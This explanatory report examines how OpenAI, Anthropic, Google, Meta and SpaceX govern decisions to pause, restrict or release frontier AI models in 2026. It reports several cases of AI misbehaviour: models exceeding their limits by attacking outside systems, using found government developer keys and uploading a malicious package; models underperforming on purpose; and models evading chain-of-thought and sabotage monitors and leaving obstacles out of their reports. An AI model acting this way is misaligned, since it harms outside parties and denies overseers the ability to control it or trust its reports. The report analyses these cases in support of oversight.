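The same announcement described a new rule for stopping work in progress. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

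If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is the most precise stopping rule in OpenAI's handling of Astra, though it isn't in the Preparedness Framework. It is well designed in that staff can stop a valuable training run over unresolved doubt, without proving that something is wrong. It also leaves the decision to people on call, who can act much faster than a committee. Its weakness is that staff can only investigate what the detectors flag. OpenAI has not published how often staff have used the rule. The later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes their authority more loosely, saying they can stop workloads "as appropriate".

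The monitoring applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra that involves tools. It estimated that the monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. OpenAI took on this substantial amount of extra computing without a legal requirement to do so.

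### The restart, the rating and the release

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It explained that new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not describe what the smaller runs had shown about alignment, though it had cited the need for such evidence as a reason to wait.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

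OpenAI resumed its largest run before publishing the rating that requires a halt, which is slightly awkward. But it had been applying its strictest controls to Astra for weeks by then, so confirming the rating probably made little difference to the restart.

The framework still required OpenAI to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. In the same announcement as the rating, it declared that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where attackers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had also built a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. (In its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company put Sol's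 figure at 48%.)

These results show an improvement on Sol, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so someone had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the next few days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

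On release day, OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

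Still, a model that can hide its abilities undermines the tests at the first step of the decision path. This did limited damage in cybersecurity, because Astra already had the highest rating. In AI self-improvement, where it was rated below High, Astra could have crossed a threshold undetected by deliberately underperforming. The framework lists underperformance as a research topic and suggests either finding a way to overcome it or assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's abilities.

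Some people inside OpenAI were uneasy too. Transformer quoted one, who works on monitoring, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it didn't like. On 9 September, after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card, the document in which it reports its tests of a model. It clarified how the Hugging Face test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

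OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September all use "we" and don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or name anyone who approved the pauses, the restart or the remaining risk. Under the framework, the release decision belonged to Altman or his designee. Altman publicly supported the delay, saying it "took us some extra time" to meet the standards for a model this capable, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. His comment doesn't establish who made each decision or whether the advisory group agreed.

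### Did OpenAI act too late?

OpenAI could reasonably be criticized for not having the August measures in place before its models attacked another company. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* observed that containment mattered more with a model near the Critical line, and that containment "keeps failing". It also noted that there was no outside referee.

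OpenAI's own documents support much of this criticism. In April 2025, it warned in the framework that a model that could get around isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Since February 2026, it had been releasing models it treated as High for cybersecurity. But at the time of the July incident, its monitoring did not cover all the training and test runs in which models used tools.

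OpenAI said it had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Those runs combined strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. These priorities were sensible, but they left out some tests designed to draw out a model's hacking skills. In hindsight, those tests look like an obvious place to monitor closely.

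OpenAI later said its own retrospective tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that OpenAI had suitable protections it was not using everywhere in its research.

OpenAI responded much more quickly to the Astra results. The evaluations took a few days, and OpenAI announced new restrictions the day after reaching its conclusion. So the criticism is strongest for the months before July, when OpenAI had rated its models High and left gaps in the monitoring of its own experiments.

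The August measures were also partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and prioritized safety research when it moved work to the new systems. A complete halt would have reduced the immediate danger further, but delayed the experiments OpenAI wanted to use to judge whether training could safely resume.

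### A second halt and a withheld model

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

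In one incident, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service and used them to get data, all of it public. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

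None of these incidents came close to the framework's definition of severe harm, and the framework has no rule for pausing training after small ones. The pause was another executive decision, and OpenAI again didn't publicly identify who made it. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. That condition leaves the restart entirely to OpenAI's judgement. The 28 August restart had at least followed a published list of security changes.

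The following Monday, 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was withholding a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also lead the agent to keep looking for a way around a restriction when it should stop and ask.

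The framework probably didn't compel this decision. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, but the concern here was how the model tended to behave. Alignment matters at the next step, because OpenAI must protect against a dangerous model acting on its own. But the framework lets the company argue that close monitoring or restricted permissions provide that protection. OpenAI could have tried to justify releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with tighter controls, but it chose to apply a stricter standard.

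This delay is the clearest public evidence that concerns from OpenAI's staff can hold up a release. The decision was fairly easy, though, because OpenAI had much less to lose than if it had delayed a flagship that customers and investors were waiting for. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI already had a leading product on the market and was giving up only an update. OpenAI also announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when lawmakers were pressing companies to slow down and Altman himself was calling for a slowdown.

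Jain publicly explained the decision, but the Associated Press did not report who made it. It could have been Altman, a delegate, or executives acting on a recommendation from the advisory group.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra cleared the bar

OpenAI kept releasing safety results while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum covered several of the same alignment tests, including the one based on the Hugging Face incident.

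On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model called GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that, by OpenAI's figures, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Both models were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The new Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

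The published alignment results are less impressive than one might expect from a model that followed a failed one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse after finding that they had become easier to trick. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

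Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, credited OpenAI with reporting these problems plainly. But he expected tests to become more misleading over time, and he took similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground. More capable models also need to be better aligned to be equally safe, because they can do more damage when they misbehave.

OpenAI mainly compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released, rather than with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld. The comparisons suggest that OpenAI required the new model to be roughly no worse than what was already on the market, with some allowance for regressions. That would be a defensible rule for an update, but OpenAI has not said that it follows one. Outsiders can't tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra did, or how much OpenAI improved its successor, without seeing the two models' scores side by side.

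The new High rating had few immediate consequences because, for self-improvement, the framework requires only strong security controls at that level. OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks, which Mowshowitz considered worthwhile but doubted would be enough when it mattered most. A Critical rating would require a halt, though again only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

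## Anthropic's trust, scaling policy and release pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies less than OpenAI on a written power to halt particular releases. Outside trustees choose most of its directors, and those directors oversee the executives who decide what to train and release. In 2026 the company restricted access to one model, delayed training another and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. As far as is publicly known, neither the trustees nor the directors ordered these steps.

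### Five kinds of shares

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders wanted something more because that status alone doesn't make directors answer to the public if they put profit first. In 2023 the company set up the trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees elect directors through a special share, and their power grew in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described at the time.

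Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. The prospectus it had filed on 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides control among five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
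| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

Classes F, T and E give their holders no share of the profits. The founders' 50.1% doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, and issuing new shares doesn't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculated that they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep the 50.1%. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

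According to the prospectus, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Shareholders therefore can't vote out directors for allowing a model to be delayed, which can help safety, but they also can't vote them out for allowing a reckless release. That leaves the trust as the main check on the founders.

### What the trust can do

Four of the seven directors can replace a chief executive or order a delay, so the trust's choice of directors could decide a dispute about safety. The trustees can't give such an order themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can advise the board and executives and replace directors whose decisions they dislike.

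*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. To stop a release, the trust would presumably work through the directors.

The trustees also need to hear about a problem in time. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's certificate of incorporation. Neither example is an ordinary release, though the trustees could learn about those in other ways.

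The same analysis found a weakness that isn't visible in the share structure. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. So for about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others if the two groups had disagreed. The trustees could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat.

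### Who the trustees are

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which protects them from executives and investors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people.

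At the end of October the trust had four members. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke formerly chaired the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, had joined that month. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the stock market listing to put more pressure on the company's unusual structure.

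Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas OpenAI's foundation has Kolter and Christiano. Trustees need less of this expertise to choose directors than they would to judge a model, but they still have to recognise when directors are getting a technical decision wrong.

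In one respect Anthropic's arrangement is cleaner. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, its trustees don't sit on the board they appoint.

### How the structure can change

Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Under the certificate in force before the listing, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. According to Anthropic's original account of the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe, since the trust was an experiment and might go wrong.

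Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. This would give employees a formal role in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff settled informally in 2023 by threatening to resign. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for releasing a dangerous model, staff who sided with him could instead join the founders in challenging the trust's powers. The founders could not override the trust this way if the staff sided with it.

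As of early October, two documents that could settle much of this were not public: the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way. The pseudonymous analyst urged Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might lead it to do so.

The balance should shift toward the trust over time, because the founders' share will lapse when enough of them leave, while the trust's share does not expire.

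### Who takes the final decision on a release

The prospectus doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board. Executives run the company under the board's supervision, so the decision is theirs by default.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, staff tested a model and reported whether it had reached a capability threshold. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then made the final decision about the threshold, the safeguards and the release. The board and the trust received the decision and the reasons for it, but the policy didn't require either body's approval for the release.

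The responsible scaling officer is a staff member who makes sure the company follows the policy. Under version 2.2, the officer also received employees' reports of violations and had to tell the board about serious ones. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. This arguably protected the rules better than OpenAI's chief executive protects his company's rules, but it gave nobody outside management a say in applying them to a model.

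Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was the responsible scaling officer in 2025, so both people who had to approve a release were founders. Both now share control of the Class F share. Kaplan's role gave safety a senior advocate with authority, but under the Three Lines Model he was part of management rather than an independent auditor.

### The promise to pause

Before February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to pause in some circumstances, mostly regardless of what competitors were doing. If a model in training reached a threshold before the company had the required security, the company had to stop training until that security was in place.

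A footnote made an exception to that promise. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, and was endangering the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

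Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest requirements into the industry recommendations. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular risk reports on its models, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the current wording may differ.

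Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first policy. It also believed that no company could meet some of the hardest security requirements alone. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued.

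This argument depends on what rivals would do during a pause. If they were less careful and continued at full speed, a pause by Anthropic would give them the lead and reduce the risk only slightly. But Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he believes Anthropic's example raises standards enough to justify this effect. He calls the process of raising standards by example a "race to the top", and says that other companies take an interest in a safety practice once they hear that recruits chose Anthropic because of it.

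Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better safety and one toward superintelligence, and that others follow it in both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the gain in safety justifies the race toward superintelligence.

A broader group made a similar complaint on 18 November, the week of the stock market listing, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitments. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The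 center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The charge about self-improvement has some support in Anthropic's own documents. As Mowshowitz reads it, the prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as the core business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei regards it as unremarkable that models already write code for filtering training data, but he thinks it would be dangerous for a company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Critics and the company therefore agree about the extreme case, but disagree about whether a company that depends commercially on getting close to it will stop in time. A written commitment would have been most useful on that question.

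### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. In testing, the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could turn some of them into working attacks. Amodei later wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and exposed risks to finance, critical infrastructure and national security. The model also alarmed officials in Washington and London.

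Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The purpose was to give defenders a head start before attackers got models of similar ability. The restriction applied to customers, and Anthropic continued to use the model internally.

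The scaling policy did not require any of this, and Anthropic said in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from the policy. It presented the decision as the company's own and did not credit the board or the trust. Executives were stricter than their written rules, as they were at OpenAI when it later decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

The condition for ending the restriction was fairly loose. Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would judge for itself when the safeguards were good enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for only 27 days.

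Amodei cited the delay in October as evidence that Anthropic accepts costs for safety. The delay probably did cost the company a lot of revenue, although some of the world's largest software companies had access in the meantime. Mowshowitz thinks that, overall, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

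### What went wrong in Anthropic's own tests

Restricting customers' access does not prevent a model from causing harm during the developer's own tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

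In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on the configuration error and partly on the models' behaviour. It judged that behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, this time on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The actions occurred during evaluations and internal use, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

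Anthropic was slower to disclose that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

### METR's review of the risk report

The risk reports are meant to explain why the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic published a redacted one in August 2026. METR had studied Anthropic's internal use of AI agents that spring, and on 20 October it published a review of the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

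METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The public version of the report left out certain examples that METR could see. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review, because someone who read only the redacted report would have come away with too favourable an impression and no way to correct it.

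METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. A conclusion that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic was preparing to train one. The report would have been more reassuring about the next model if good monitoring and alignment had been the main reason.

### The November 2026 pause

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up with the models' abilities. By Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus a month later showed that Anthropic was willing to bring in outside evaluators on its own but wanted other measures to apply to the whole industry. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had begun to slow some of its work without waiting for anyone else.

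Amodei described three separate measures, which news reports partly conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a release. But the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes them as a pause in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

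| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening monitoring and controls | Completion of that work |
| Pretraining of the next model, from November to January | The security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment fell short of a new, higher standard | Enough progress by January, or else a longer delay |

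The release pause has no end date. It covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer a model to selected users, as it did with Mythos. Amodei described the limit on internal deployment in the past tense, so that limit may already have ended.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pretraining delay proactive and said no incident had caused it. OpenAI's first training pause of the year, by contrast, followed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's executives had plenty of reasons to want a higher standard, since METR had published its criticism less than six weeks earlier and the company had disclosed a series of incidents. But Amodei did not attribute the delay to any of them.

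He also doesn't say who decided on the delay. The essay says "We recently decided", which could mean Amodei, a group of executives or the board. He doesn't cite a threshold in the scaling policy that required the company to act, so the decision looks like another voluntary one, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Dropping the promise clearly hasn't prevented Anthropic from pausing, but it has made it harder for outsiders to predict when the company will pause, or to object if it doesn't.

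Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The founders' voting control would have protected them from an investor revolt, but this delay didn't lead to one.

### How much difference the delays make

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the group's model estimated the resulting median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low.

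The two figures measure different things. Pretraining starts six weeks late, but Anthropic's researchers can spend those weeks improving algorithms and planning experiments. They can therefore make up much of the lost time later, which is why Lifland stresses that research and development didn't stop.

By the same model, a measure that attracted less attention could matter more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait slows the feedback loop because each new model starts contributing to its successor later. Amodei wants the law to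 require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These estimates are very uncertain, and they leave out two of Anthropic's aims for the delay, protecting the model's weights from theft and improving alignment. Six weeks might be enough to fix a known security weakness, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from teams that build models. If they stay there, the effects could last longer than a six-week delay.

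Lifland's larger objection is that Anthropic should pause all AI research and development and press for an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but doesn't tie that promise to any particular test result.

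### Who can check the decision to resume

Some outsiders should now be able to see how Anthropic makes that judgement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices in September. By the end of November, METR, SecureBio and Accenture had people working inside the company with what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to its models. This is much better than reviewing a finished report, because an evaluator who is there in January could examine whether the classifiers and the security have improved before training restarts.

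However, the evaluators can't make Anthropic wait longer. Amodei has proposed letting the government block releases, internal training or internal deployment that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this despite expecting "many huge problems", because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. No such law exists yet, so Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has met its own standard.

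## Safety decisions at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX have no counterpart to OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. They earn most of their money from businesses other than AI models, and they rely largely on the managers, lawyers and compliance staff who handle their other risks to decide whether a model is safe. SpaceX joined this group in February 2026, when it took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Founders control the shareholder vote at all three companies, so other investors can't vote out the people who made a safety decision they object to.

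| | Google | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews test results | An unnamed "governance function" | Research and product teams, plus other reviewers as needed | Not stated |
| Who approves a release | The same function | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated |
| The board's role under the framework | Unclear | General oversight of product and regulatory compliance | Not stated |
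| Who controls the vote | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk |

None of the three frameworks makes a board committee responsible for AI safety. A committee with a broader remit, such as risk or compliance, might still cover it, but its members would have to decide for themselves to put a dangerous model on the agenda.

### Google's unnamed deciders

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for Google's Gemini models. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, sets thresholds for a model's ability to help people make weapons, attack computer systems or manipulate others on a large scale. It also sets thresholds for speeding up AI research. A model reaches the highest of these if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

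Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches one of this tier's thresholds if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it will undermine human control.

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google staff test how close it has come to each threshold. They set an alert level slightly below the main thresholds, so a model is less likely to cross a main threshold unnoticed between assessments. If the model has reached a main threshold, staff write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument.

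A model that has crossed a threshold for AI research or loss of control needs the same approval for risky internal uses, such as building security infrastructure.

The conditions for approval are fairly loose, though. Google may consider what other public models can do, so if a rival already offers a similar model with weak safeguards, Google can reason that its own release adds little risk. That is often true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google can also accept security below the recommended level if it matches how others protect similar models.

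Once a model reaches a threshold, the framework's only condition for further training is security. Google must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing the model externally, but not before continuing to develop it or using it internally.

Google doesn't say who makes up the governance function. It could be a committee of safety researchers or a group of executives who are also responsible for meeting the launch date. The framework names no councils and doesn't specify who appoints the members or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them, so an outsider can't tell who has the authority to stop a release.

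At least once a year, Google assesses whether its safety framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment. These could include the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or only committees of managers. Google doesn't say that these bodies must approve the assessment, and it doesn't commit to publishing it. If the assessment found that a team had skipped a required test, the public might never know.

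Google added a three-sentence section on governance in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement overall but called the governance section "thin" and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes between them, through shares with ten votes each. They could replace directors who allowed a dangerous model to be released, but Google's safety framework doesn't require anyone to tell them about such a model.

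### Meta's two named officers

Meta is much clearer about who decides. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff usually test a version of the model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate it as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". The rating determines which protections the model needs:

- At high, Meta can release the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
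- At critical, Meta must also meet conditions before it continues development. A model gets this rating if developing it further could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would make a catastrophe possible in a way that Meta can't mitigate.

After staff add safeguards, they assess the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the release. Under one passage, either officer can approve a model, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so a director who wanted to block a launch would be opposing a superior who may be able to approve it anyway.

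Meta is developing a system for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports will go to an internal governance team and to both of the officers who approve models, so an employee who thinks one of those officers ignored a test result would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it.

Meta's publication rules are more detailed than Google's. With each major release, Meta promises to publish a report covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for approving the model. The report must also describe the internal process that recommended the release, and any sign that training has made the model's reasoning harder to read. Meta says it will regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate", which lets Meta decide when to send them.

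Meta announced its updated framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report for its new model, Muse Spark. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had extensively evaluated the model under the framework before deployment. Publishing a safety report is useful, but because Meta announced the new rules and the model on the same day, nobody outside the company could check whether it had settled the rules before it saw the evaluation results.

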